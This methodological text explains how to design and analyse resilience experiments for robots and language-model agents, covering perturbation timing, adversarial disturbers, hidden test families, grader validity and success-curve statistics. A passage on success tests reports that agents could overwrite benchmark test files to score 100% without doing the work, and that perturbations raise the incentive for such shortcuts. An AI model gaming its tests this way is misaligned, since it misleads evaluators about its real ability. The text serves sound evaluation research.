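An experimenter can time the start of a perturbation by the clock or by the agent's progress. Suppose a fast robot needs 20 minutes to reach the dock and a slow one needs 40, and both pass through the same corridor halfway. If the corridor closes at minute 15, the fast robot passed through it five minutes earlier and the slow one hasn't reached it yet. The fast robot will look resilient to a closure it never encountered. If the corridor closes at minute 25, the fast robot has finished.

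If the corridor instead closes when each robot has covered 40% of its route, it closes at minute 8 for the fast robot and minute 16 for the slow one, and both have to deal with the closure. The slow robot is still at a disadvantage, because under the 60-minute limit it has 44 minutes left, while the fast robot has 52.

Clock timing is right when the real disturbance happens at a fixed time, such as a gate that shuts at six. Speed then gives real protection, so it deserves credit. Timing by progress is better for comparing how well algorithms cope once they are perturbed. Leaf and colleagues used it for groups of robots that choose a site by voting, and removed robots once 15%, 35% or 60% of the group favoured the same site. This method requires a measure of progress that means the same thing for both algorithms. A run that never reaches the threshold is never perturbed, and dropping such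 runs would make the algorithm look better than it is, since they are likely to be among its worst.

The onset of a perturbation can also be confounded with its kind. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into the software tools that language-model agents call. Each fault was set to occur at the first suitable call once the number of calls reached half the number of user requests in the task. Timeouts and silently corrupted results could affect any call, and occurred at a median of step 2. Missing tools and renamed parameters could occur only when the agent called a particular tool, and did so at a median of step 5. Comparing the two groups therefore also means comparing earlier faults with later ones.

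Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The rate was 39.9%, compared with the 63.3% of cases in which two undisturbed runs of the same task ended in the same state. The missing tool's late onset may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because renamed parameters came just as late and had no clear effect. Drawing the onset for every kind of perturbation from the same range of steps would rule out timing as a cause of the difference.

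How long a perturbation lasts can decide which algorithm performs better. A robot that waits at a closed door arrives sooner than one that takes a 15-minute detour if the door opens after 5 minutes. If the door stays shut for good, the waiting robot never arrives. Kraishan's faults occurred once and later calls worked normally, so retrying was often reasonable. In the Monopoly test, the change began during one of 100 games and stayed for the rest. Disturbances can also recur. Gu and colleagues found that attacking a simulated four-legged robot every 100 steps did more harm than attacking it every 500.

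### Random, hand-picked or searched for

Random perturbations drawn from a stated distribution are the natural choice for estimating an average, but they are poor at finding rare weaknesses. If 1% of possible perturbations are fatal to an agent, 100 random draws will miss all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Hand-picking perturbations relies on knowledge of the task. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) start from conditions that look difficult, such as a high initial speed for a cart balancing a pole, then spread further tests as evenly as possible over the remaining conditions. This took less than half the testing effort of random choice. The even spread is necessary because an agent can pass a hard case and fail an easier one. They vary only the start conditions, so their results don't show how to pick a change that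 arrives halfway through a run.

In a search, a program tries perturbations, observes the results and moves towards those that do more damage. The program needs some sign that it is getting closer to a failure, and a well-trained agent may give none. For example, every successful run with the cart and pole earns the same reward. Searches can also look more productive than they are. *DreamTest* (2026) warns that a search which starts from known failures may just replay them, and that failures recorded during training may no longer occur in the finished agent. Its remedy is to rerun each case with the final agent and count only new failures.

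Even an honest search doesn't estimate how often an agent will fail in use. If 40 of 100 perturbations found by search defeat a robot, its operators have up to 40 weaknesses to look into, but they can't conclude that the robot will fail 40% of the time.

### A power-grid controller and three disturbers

Random disturbances and those found by search can have very different effects. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a controller trained to keep the lines of a simulated power grid from overloading. The grid is a standard test network with 14 nodes. Each step represents five minutes, and an episode lasts 8,064 steps (28 days) unless the grid fails earlier. The results are averages over 35 episodes.

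All three disturbers falsify the readings that the controller receives, but do not change the grid itself. The random disturber imitates faulty measurements. At each step it has a fixed probability, from 20% to 100%, of picking one new reading and either setting it to zero or multiplying it by a random factor. The change lasts half an hour on average. The gradient disturber calculates at each step which changes of up to 10% would most lower the controller's rating of its best action. The learned disturber was trained against the controller and chooses when to act. It can replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, or shift readings by up to 10% to provoke a particular action.

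| Disturber | Survival time | Total reward | Reward per action | Actions changed per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, at 20% | about 95% | above 90% | well below 100% | 6.1 |
| Gradient | above 90% | above 90% | above 120% | 1.7 |
| Learned | below 30% | below 30% | below 30% | 53.4 |

The percentages are relative to the undisturbed controller. Someone who tested only with random faults at the 20% setting would have concluded that the controller was nearly immune to bad data.

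It is harder to tell how much of the collapse came from the learned disturber's skill in choosing false readings and how much from the stronger readings available to it. The number of false readings doesn't explain the collapse. At its highest setting, the random disturber adds one at every step, each lasting six steps on average, so about six are active at once, twice the learned disturber's limit of three. But only the learned disturber can use very large numbers. A fourth disturber that picked at random from the learned disturber's options would have separated the two explanations. A simple plausibility check might catch a reading of zero or a very large one, although Tjhay and colleagues present both deliberate disturbers as designed to escape human notice.

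Gu and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison when they let a language model choose the noise for their four-legged robot from the same range as a random source. The model's noise did more harm, but it may have been stronger on average, because the model could keep choosing values near the top of the range.

The 95% is also ambiguous because it is an average survival time. It could mean that 95% of episodes ran to the end and the rest failed immediately, or that every episode failed 95% of the way through. For the goal "keep the grid running for 28 days", power would be 0.95 in the first case and zero in the second.

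The recovery measures in the same study show that counting dips alone can mislead. Performance dipped 0.38 times per 1,000 steps under the learned disturber, less often than under any other, even though this disturber ruined the controller's performance.

A score above 120% means that reward per action, the total reward divided by the number of times the controller did something other than wait, was more than 1.2 times its baseline value. If the total reward was no higher than in the baseline, the controller must have acted at least a sixth less often (1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 0.17). Tjhay and colleagues take the high score as further evidence of resilience, but it may only mean that the disturber made some actions look unattractive, the controller skipped them, and the grid mostly kept running without them. That would suggest that some of the controller's usual actions were unnecessary, which is useful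 to know but isn't a gain in resilience.

An agent can perform better under perturbation than at baseline. The Monopoly agent rose from 76% to 94% under one set of changes, perhaps because the new rules suited it better than they suited its opponents. A score above 100% is a reason to look at the numerator and the denominator separately.

### When other agents react

Some disturbances come from other agents that change their behaviour in response to the first disturbance. *The Resilience Game* (Goodrich, Leaf and colleagues, 2023) studies this with three simulated sales agents who compete over a network of 80 potential adopters. Each agent sells one of three technologies and has its own area. An adopter takes up a technology once enough neighbours have it, and a visiting sales agent counts as a neighbour. The study tests seven thresholds for adoption: one, two or three neighbours, or 15%,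 25%, 35% or 45% of them. The two-neighbour rule is the baseline, and the other six are external perturbations.

The sales agents can each stay in their own area, tour the areas together, or defect and sell to anyone. A joint plan is an equilibrium of the resilience game if no agent has a reason to abandon it under any of the outside perturbations. When each agent wants the best available payoff given what the others do, neither cooperative plan is an equilibrium, because an agent always gains by defecting alone. If all defect, they do badly, and very badly under the difficult rules. Agents that are content with any payoff above a set level have no reason to leave the joint tour, even when a perturbation lowers their payoffs. If they keep to separate areas, they have a reason to change plan under the two strictest rules (three neighbours, or 45%), though not to defect. These results for contented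 agents hold only if that level is not too high.

Holding the outside change constant doesn't hold the whole disturbance constant, because the other agents may react to it. An experimenter can run one set of trials with the other agents held to their baseline behaviour, which isolates the direct effect, and a second set in which they can respond. The difference between the two success curves is due to their reactions. If the other agents are themselves the perturbation, severity has several parts. Aldawsari and Pournaras (2025), in *Optimization under Attack*, vary how many agents are adversarial, how strongly each favours its own interest, and where each one sits in the network.

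### Keeping some perturbations secret

Resilience is supposed to be about the unexpected, but publishing a list of perturbations lets an agent's designers prepare for them. If the list includes a closed corridor, for example, they can write a rule for it or train the agent on thousands of closed corridors. Even if the agent isn't told what is coming in the trial, a good score may then show only that its designers prepared it for the listed perturbations.

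Evaluators usually keep some of the perturbations secret from the teams that build the agents. In SAIL-ON, as Kejriwal and Thomas describe it, the teams that built the agents were independent of the team that injected the changes. The agents had to react immediately, without going offline to retrain. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists eight levels of novelty in the programme: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events.

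The experimenter should hold back whole families of perturbations, such as everything that affects sensing, and not just a few members of each. A designer who has seen corridor A close will expect that corridor B might close too. Research on image classifiers supports holding back whole families. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) concludes that robustness tends to carry over to corruptions that look similar to those used in training, and probably not to dissimilar ones. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that training against one type of perturbation can even make a classifier worse at handling another. These results are about single images, not agents that act over time, but they give no reason to expect easy transfer between families.

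Keeping the list of perturbations hidden prevents designers from tailoring their algorithms to it, but doesn't make the list representative of what will happen in the world, since someone still had to think of every item. A hidden test also provides less evidence than the number of trials suggests. Suppose an algorithm passes all three hidden families of perturbations, with 1,000 trials in each. Even if someone had drawn those families at random from all possible ones, an algorithm that copes with only 37% of families would pass all three about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Once the designers have seen a family, it is no longer hidden, so each new round of testing needs new ones.

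### Counting the trials

Suppose the experimenter chooses three kinds of perturbation for the loading-dock robot, each at three severities and three onsets. With 100 trials in each of the 27 cells, the experiment needs 2,700 trials, plus 100 baseline trials, which can serve all the cells because an undisturbed run has no onset. If every trial took the full 60 minutes, one robot would have to run continuously for 2,800 hours, or nearly 117 days. Testing a second algorithm would double the total, and using three durations instead of one would triple the 2,700 perturbed trials.

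Severity is the easiest place to save. Instead of running 100 trials at each of three levels, the experimenter can draw a new severity x for every trial, anywhere from 0 (no disturbance) to 1 (the strongest planned), and fit a curve such as

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-bx)}},$$

where p(x) is the probability of success by the deadline, and the data determine a and b. With 100 trials for each pair of kind and onset, the experiment now needs 3 × 3 × 100 = 900 trials plus the 100 baseline trials. The total falls from 2,800 to 1,000.

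The fitted curve also gives the severity at which success falls below a threshold, which is more useful than knowing that the robot passed at "low" and failed at "medium". If a = 3 and b = 4, success falls from 95% at x = 0 to 73% at x = 0.5 and 27% at x = 1. It crosses a threshold of 80% at x ≈ 0.40, so the robot is resilient up to a severity of about 0.4.

The saving makes the estimates less precise. In this example, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) at x = 0.5 is about 5 percentage points, compared with 4 if all 100 trials had been at exactly that severity. At x = 1 it is about 9 points, compared with 4. Drawing more of the severities from the upper end would reduce the error at x = 1.

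The method also assumes that success falls smoothly as severity rises. This assumption is wrong if the agent always succeeds up to some severity and always fails beyond it, as a planner might when it runs out of memory. It is also wrong if success rises with severity and then falls, as it did with the grades of attribute changes in Monopoly. To check the assumption, the experimenter can divide the trials into four or five bands of severity and compare the success rate in each band with the fitted curve. If they clearly disagree, the experimenter should go back to fixed levels or use a more flexible curve.

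## Checking that a trial tests what it is meant to test

A trial can run smoothly and still give a misleading result. The closed corridor may have left the robot no route to the dock, or the robot may have passed through before it closed. The robot may have had no way to find out about the closure, or the software that records arrivals may count something else. Running more trials would only repeat these errors, but a few pilot runs in each cell can expose them before the main experiment starts.

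### The goal must still be reachable

Impossible trials limit the power an algorithm can score. If a perturbation leaves no route to the goal in 20 of 100 trials, no algorithm can score above 0.8. An algorithm that succeeds in 72 of the 80 possible trials scores 0.72 instead of 0.9, so with θ = 0.8 it fails because of the experimenter's mistake. Leaf and colleagues avoided this by setting aside the maze condition that had no way out.

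The most direct way to check that a trial can be passed under perturbation is to produce one successful run with the perturbation in place. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends an automatic oracle solver, a program that already has the solution and carries it out. The solver must also finish within the trial's time limit. If a corridor closes at minute 40 of a 60-minute trial and the shortest way round takes 25 minutes, the robot can reach the dock, but not in time to pass. If the solver fails, the trial may still be passable by a route the solver wasn't given.

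Designers of tests for language-model agents often write tasks so that the agent has a way to recover. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) gives each of its 30 tasks an alternative recovery path. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) draw each task as a graph of tool calls and list every valid path through it before having a language model write the user's request. *AgentPerturb* uses a second language model to check, among other things, that its edits leave a successful path. Mistakes still get through such processes. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) recounts that researchers found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench, a popular set of simulated customer-service jobs, and that a later version corrected them.

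Even when every task has a solution, chance can decide which behaviour looks good. If a fault happens to disappear on the next call, an agent that blindly repeats itself looks resilient, but a sensible retry fails if the fault happens to persist. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes in advance what each run requires. In some runs, the original tool remains usable and retrying can work. In others, one tool is blocked throughout and the agent must switch to an equivalent. In the rest, every path is blocked and the agent should stop and pass the case on. These impossible runs are used only for training, because the existing graders give no credit for stopping correctly. Zhu, Ma and colleagues do give credit for stopping when a task has no alternative path. Either choice is defensible, but stopping correctly needs its own success curve because it is a different goal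 from finishing the task.

Anyone who uses impossible tasks on purpose also has to check them. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) makes tasks impossible by removing the tools they depend on. People checked 283 of these tasks and confirmed that over 94% were impossible. In the rest, an agent that found another way to do the task could lose marks for not giving up.

### The perturbation must take effect

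A fault attached to one tool does not affect an agent that uses a different tool. Zhu, Ma and colleagues solve this by attaching the fault to whichever of several interchangeable tools the agent calls first and leaving the others intact. This method does not work for a disturbance that arrives at a fixed time, which a fast agent can avoid by finishing before it arrives.

Suppose a fault strikes at step 50 and each of two agents gets 100 trials:

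| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded before step 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Struck by the fault | 40 | 100 |
| Struck and still succeeded | 20 | 70 |
| Success over all trials | 80% | 70% |
| Success over struck trials | 50% | 70% |

An operator can use the figures over all trials to choose the agent more likely to finish a job when a fault is due at step 50. A is the better choice, partly because of its speed. The figures over struck trials give how often each agent succeeded once the fault had reached it, but they don't show that B copes better with the fault.

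However, A's behaviour determined which of its trials count as struck. Its 40 struck trials are the ones it was slow on, which are likely to be the hard ones. Suppose both agents had the same 100 tasks, 60 easy and 40 hard, and A finished all the easy ones before step 50. The table above would then be the same whether B succeeded on 54 easy tasks and 16 hard ones or on 42 easy and 28 hard. In the first case, B's success rate on the hard tasks was 40%, against 50% for A. In the second it was 70%, so B did cope better.

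A fair comparison of recovery would use only the tasks on which the fault strikes both agents. *Using modified intention-to-treat as a principal stratum estimator* defines the equivalent quantity for medical trials. In the notation of this example it is

$$E\big[\,Y_A - Y_B \;\big|\; S_A = S_B = 1\,\big],$$

where Y is 1 if the agent succeeds and S is 1 if the fault strikes it. The experimenter can estimate this by giving both agents the same tasks and comparing them on the 40 where A was struck. The match is only approximate if the agents make random choices, since A might finish a task before step 50 on one run and not on the next. It's often easier to strike earlier, or to time the fault by progress, so that it reaches every run.

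In medicine, dropping the unexposed cases is sometimes reasonable. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) discusses a trial of two methods of giving fluid during emergency bowel surgery, in which some patients' operations are cancelled after they join. These patients get no benefit from either method, so including them pulls the measured difference towards zero. The method of giving fluid is also unlikely to affect whether the operation goes ahead. With agents A and B, however, dropping the cases that were not struck could bias the comparison, because the algorithm under test helps decide which agents are struck.

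*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) shows that selecting cases by something the treatment may have changed can bias a result in either direction and by any amount. It reports that 35 of 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals selected cases this way or made a statistical adjustment with the same flaw.

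Zhu, Ma and colleagues report both task completion and fault recovery for language-model agents, and models can rank differently on the two. When a tool returned an explicit error and stayed broken, MiniMax-M2.7 completed 22.75% of tasks and Qwen3.5-397B completed 18.75%, but Qwen recovered from 28.36% of the faults it met, compared with 24.16% for MiniMax. The rankings could differ even if neither model avoided any faults, because "recovery" here means handling the fault, whether or not the agent gets the rest of the task right. MiniMax also completed more tasks when there were no faults, 56.5% compared with 42% for Qwen.

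### The agent must have had a fair chance to respond

A perturbation that takes effect and leaves the goal reachable is still unfair if nothing the agent can observe would reveal it. For example, if the loading-dock robot receives a false dock number and has no way to check it, it will go to the wrong dock however good its algorithm is.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, study this problem for language-model agents that receive false results from their tools. They injected four kinds of fault into the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench:

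| Fault | What the agent is told | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Return date | a return flight earlier than the real one | the outbound flight, in the same message |
| Payment source | the wrong type of payment | the payment's identifier, in the same message |
| Item option | the wrong version of an ordered product | the product record, once matched to the order |
| Write effect | a change to a booking succeeded, when it did not | reading the booking again |

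Information counts as contrary evidence only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the false result, concerns the same item and the same request, is unaffected by the fault, and is enough to contradict that result given what the agent already knows. For example, a product record that lists the versions on sale is related information, but the agent can't use it to refute the false result without being able to tell which version the customer ordered.

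He and colleagues then identify two steps in each run. T_E is when the contrary evidence has fully reached the agent, and T_S is when the agent first uses the affected fact, rightly or wrongly, in a message or tool call. The evidence was in time if T_E < T_S, too late if T_S < T_E, and absent if it never arrived.

Before any agent runs, they also check that each case gives it a fair chance. They include a case only if they can show at least one permitted sequence of actions in which the evidence arrives before the fact is used. Thirty cases of each kind passed. Five models then produced 1,191 runs with a fault, which took effect in 1,189 of them. Each model faced faults only in tasks it had already solved without one, so the set of tasks differed slightly between models. The differences in timing between models remained when He and colleagues used only the tasks that all five had solved.

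The main results use the first run of each model on each case. For the return date and the payment source, the evidence was always in time because it came with the false result. Agents accepted the false return date in all 149 runs and the false payment type in 89 of 150, so in these runs they clearly failed to use information they already had. For the item option, agents accepted the fault in 15 of the 25 runs where the evidence was in time and in 32 of the 33 where it was late.

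The write-effect fault gave the most varied results, because the agent had to decide to look at the booking again. The shares that He and colleagues report for each model correspond to these numbers of runs:

| Model | In time | Too late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
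| Total | 57 | 27 | 57 |

Agents accepted the false report of success in 101 of these 141 runs, but in only 17 of the 101 did they do so despite timely evidence to the contrary. The evidence never appeared in 57 and appeared too late in 27. Together with the table, these counts imply that agents accepted the falsehood in 17 of the 57 runs with timely evidence (30%) and in all 84 runs without it.

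Agents that choose to check may be more careful in other ways, so the gap between 30% and 100% doesn't measure how much the evidence helped, which is why He et al. call their comparison descriptive. They test causation more directly in a paired experiment on four of the models, removing a cue that prompted agents to read the booking again. Without the cue, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to zero, and the number in which the agent accepted the fault rose from 76 to 115. A small change in an interface's wording can therefore look like a large change in an agent's resilience.

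For a success curve, a run should still count as a failure if the agent could have checked but didn't. Checking is part of what the algorithm is supposed to do, and the admission test has established that it was possible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's runs failed because it never looked at the booking in time, so they don't test whether it would have believed what it saw.

He and colleagues recommend that experimenters determine for each case whether evidence could arrive in time, and for each run whether it did. They also recommend reporting every claim with the number of runs that could support it, so a claim about ignoring timely evidence should be based on the 57 runs, not the 141. Finally, reports should distinguish between preventing an error, later retracting it, and repairing its effects. After the write-effect fault, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence too late no longer stood by the falsehood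 at the end, but they had already acted on it. Of the 17 that saw the evidence in time and accepted the falsehood anyway, 14 still stood by it at the end.

The last recommendation is to check automatic judges against human judgments, both on whether an agent relied on the falsehood and on when it first did. One language-model judge, given a description of the fault, was fairly good at identifying agents that had accepted it, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.82. However, it found the exact step in only 49% of cases. It also gave verdicts on 20 agents that had not accepted the fault, and wrongly classified 16 of them as having done so.

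### The success test must measure the intended goal

An agent can score well under a perturbation while pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and mostly ignored the coin.

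During training, reaching the end and getting the coin were the same event, so an experimenter could have recorded either. Once the coin moves, recording arrivals at the end would make the agent look almost perfectly resilient. Recording coins is right, but it still overstates the agent's resilience, because the agent sometimes runs into a coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a simple baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so with θ = 0.5 both would pass as resilient to moving the coin. Langosco and colleagues estimated the rate of accidental success by counting how often the player would touch an invisible coin. Any score needs to be compared with a rate of this kind.

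They also separated runs in which the agent died or got stuck from runs in which it reached the end without the coin. A success curve counts both as failures, but they need different fixes. More practice at dodging enemies wouldn't have taught the agent to pursue the coin, whereas placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the training coins over the last fifth of the level, and the agent could then handle coins placed anywhere.

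More recent tests of language-model agents have had a cruder problem, because an agent could pass some of them without doing anything. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The tasks that the empty agent passed were intentionally impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader counted them as solved if the database was unchanged at the end, as it is when an agent does nothing. Perturbations can make this worse. If a broken tool causes an agent to give up, this kind of grader rewards it, and the agent's score on those tasks may even rise.

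Some graders can also be tampered with. Zhu, Jin and colleagues showed that in SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the files containing the tests and score 100% without completing any job. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found 24 tasks in another benchmark, AutoLab, where an agent could earn a score without the intended ability. Such tests are unsound even though several agents did the work honestly, because the next agent may take the shortcut. An agent also has more reason to look for a shortcut when a perturbation blocks the honest route.

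Errors can also make an agent look worse than it is. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, changes to real websites broke 13 of the 46 problems in the browser section, and one leading agent's score was 28 percentage points too low. Many of the graders searched for page elements that no longer existed. A deliberate perturbation can cause the same error if it alters something the grader relies on, for example by disabling the sensor that registers the robot's arrival.

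Running two extra agents through every cell, with and without the perturbation, would catch many of these errors. An agent that does nothing should score zero, and the oracle solver should succeed every time. If the solver passes the baseline but fails under the perturbation, the log of the run should show whether it reached the goal. If it did, the perturbation has broken the grader. If it didn't, the perturbation has blocked the route the solver uses, and the experimenter must check whether another route remains.

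## Running the trials and estimating the success curve

Once the pilot runs have passed these checks, the experimenter fixes the cells, the number of trials n in each, and one time limit for all of them. The trials then run to success, final failure or the limit, and the experimenter records when and how each one ended. The estimated success curve is

$$\hat p(t)=\frac{\text{number of trials that succeeded by time } t}{n}.$$

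The estimated success curve rises by 1/n at each success, where n is the number of trials. The experimenter reads power and t_sat from this curve. With 50 trials and θ = 0.8, for example, t_sat is the time of the fortieth success.

### What to record

The clock should cover everything a user would have to wait for. *ACAP* (2026), which tests coding agents that control robots, times each run from the moment the agent takes over, and includes reasoning, waiting and recovery but not setup. If an agent stops early without succeeding, *ACAP* records its time as at least the full budget of 30 minutes, so that giving up never looks fast. A success curve doesn't need this rule because it already counts failed runs.

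The experimenter should define failure before the first trial. In the push tests of *PredActor* (2026), a humanoid robot fails as soon as its base drops below 0.55 metres, its pelvis tilts by 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) or its body turns at 1 radian per second. Robots that fail early still count in every denominator when the researchers compare designs. *PredActor* also excludes some generated motions as impossible to evaluate because its tracking software could not accept them. Excluding such motions from a success curve would be a mistake if the algorithm under test had produced them, because an agent that issues an impossible command has failed at its task.

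| How the trial ended | Example | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Success | the robot arrives at minute 18 | the curve rises at minute 18 |
| Final failure | the robot tips over | the trial stays in n and never raises the curve |
| Time limit | the robot is still driving at minute 60 | the same |
| Outside interruption | the computer stops the job at minute 25 | the curve needs a correction |
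| Invalid trial | the corridor failed to close | the experimenter reruns it and reports how many there were |

The trials also have to be independent. If both the program and the simulator are deterministic, a hundred runs from the same conditions give no more information than one. The variation then has to come from drawing new start positions, traffic or perturbations for each trial from a stated distribution, and the curve describes success over that distribution.

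Language-model agents' results vary even on identical tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, across 60,000 attempts at the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, scores from a single pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero does not make the runs repeatable. Shuffling the order of the baseline and perturbed trials also helps, because otherwise a worn battery or an update to an externally hosted model may affect only one cell.

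### Trials that never finish

If every trial has the same time limit, unfinished trials need no correction. With a 60-minute limit, the success curve ends at minute 60, and a robot still driving then has not arrived by any time on the curve.

Unequal limits are harder. Suppose four of ten trials succeed, at minutes 10, 20, 30 and 40. Another four ran on a computer that stops every job after 25 minutes, and the last two were still going at minute 50. Dividing four by ten gives 40%, which is probably too low, because four of the robots had no chance to arrive after minute 25. The Kaplan–Meier estimate corrects for this:

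$$1-\hat p(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where dᵢ is the number of successes at time tᵢ and nᵢ is the number of trials still running just before it. In this example the product is 9/10 × 8/9 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.4, so the estimated chance of success by minute 40 is 60%. Eight trials were still running at minute 25, and half of the four that could continue went on to succeed. The estimate assumes that half of the four interrupted ones would have done so too.

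*Too much information* (2022) applies the method to logic-puzzle solvers that the researchers stopped early, and notes that it gives the ordinary curve when no run is cut short. The method is valid only if the interruption had nothing to do with how the trial was going. If an operator tends to switch off robots that look lost, the estimate will be too high.

Irreversible failures must not go into this calculation as unfinished trials. Take ten trials with successes at minutes 10, 20, 30 and 40, final failures at 5, 15, 25 and 35, and two trials that run out of time at 50. Four robots out of ten arrived, so the answer is 40%. Someone who enters the four breakdowns as interruptions gets

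$$1-\frac{8}{9}\times\frac{6}{7}\times\frac{4}{5}\times\frac{2}{3}\approx 0.59.$$

This 19-point error favours algorithms that break down early. Each broken robot drops out of nᵢ, so the estimate gives it the same chance of arriving later as the healthy robots. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark that uses the Kaplan–Meier estimate on real robots, distinguishes timeouts from hard failures. It treats a timed-out robot as still working when the researchers stopped watching, and gives a hard failure an infinite time to success.

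If a cell has both breakdowns and unequal time limits, keeping every broken robot in the count can make the estimate too low. Suppose that in 100 trials, half the robots break at minute 5 and the other half would arrive at minute 50, so the true chance of success is 50%. Fifty trials have a limit of 10 minutes and fifty have a limit of 100, with breakdowns spread evenly between them. At minute 50, the 25 working robots with the longer limit arrive. If all 50 broken robots are still in the count, the estimate is 25/75, or 33%. Keeping each broken robot in nᵢ only until its own limit would have ended the trial corrects this, because 25 of them leave the count at minute 10 and the estimate becomes 25/50. The Aalen–Johansen estimator, which most statistical packages include, gives the same answer without needing to know the limits. Giving every trial the same limit avoids the problem.

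### How far off the curve may be

In the loading-dock example, the robot arrived in eight of ten trials with the corridor closed. The textbook margin of error for such a share is 1.96 standard errors either way, but it behaves badly with few trials. After ten successes in ten, it would be zero. The Wilson interval works better. It keeps every value of p for which the observed share would lie within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that p instead of from the data. Solving for the two ends gives

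$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

The interval runs from 49% to 94% for eight successes in ten trials, from 67% to 89% for 40 in 50, and from 74% to 85% for 160 in 200. Intervals made this way contain the true value in about 95% of experiments, but a safety case may need a guarantee of at least 95%. The Clopper–Pearson interval provides that guarantee but is wider. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) revives a little-used, tighter version of it to get a lower bound on a robot's success rate from as few trials as possible.

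A Wilson interval covers one deadline, chosen in advance. Someone who looks along the whole curve for an interesting spot needs a margin that holds everywhere at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides one:

$$P\Big(\max_t|\hat p(t)-p(t)|>\varepsilon\Big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is about 19 percentage points for 50 trials and 10 for 200. Shifting the estimated curve up and down by ε gives a band that contains the entire true curve with at least 95% probability. At 50 trials, the Wilson interval for a single point on the curve extends at most about 13 percentage points either way, so the band is about six points wider on each side.

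The band also gives a range for t_sat. The true curve cannot reach θ before the top of the band does, and must reach it by the time the bottom does. The band extends ε above and below the estimated curve, so the range starts when the estimated curve reaches θ − ε and ends when it reaches θ + ε.

With ten trials, ε is 43 percentage points, which makes this range nearly useless. For θ = 0.8, the range for the closed corridor starts at the fourth arrival, in minute 26, and has no upper limit within the hour. The efficiency of 0.22 calculated earlier could be anything from 0 to 0.57.

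With 200 trials and θ = 0.8, the range runs from the 141st arrival to the 180th. How many minutes that is depends on the slope of the curve. Here are two invented robots with a limit of 60 minutes:

| | 141st arrival | 160th arrival (estimated t_sat) | 180th arrival | Range for efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep curve near θ | minute 19 | minute 21 | minute 24 | 0.60 to 0.68 |
| Flat curve near θ | minute 19 | minute 33 | never | 0 to 0.68 |

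The second robot arrives 174 times in all, so its estimated power is 0.87, but the lower edge of its band stays below 0.8. Its efficiency is hardly measurable, even though the experimenter ran as many trials with it as with the first robot.

An experimenter who fixed θ beforehand and wants t_sat only for that threshold can use a narrower range. The number of trials that succeed by the true t_sat varies around 160 with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 5.7, so the range can run from about the 149th arrival to the 172nd. For the robot with the flat curve, this range might still stretch from minute 25 to minute 56.

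### How many trials

The number of trials needed, n, can be calculated from a target margin like those above. A single point on the curve needs the most trials when the success probability is 50%, in which case n = 1.96² × 0.25 / margin².

| Margin (95% confidence) | One point on the curve | The whole curve |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 trials | 185 trials |
| ±5 points | 385 trials | 738 trials |

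Halving the margin takes about four times as many trials. According to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025), the margin is about 1/√n when the number of trials n is at least 36 and the observed success rate is between 25% and 75%.

Telling two algorithms apart takes more, because both estimates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success probabilities p₁ and p₂ (80% statistical power) at the usual 5% significance level, each algorithm needs about

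$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials. For 80% against 70% that is about 290 each, though running both algorithms on matched trials can reduce it.

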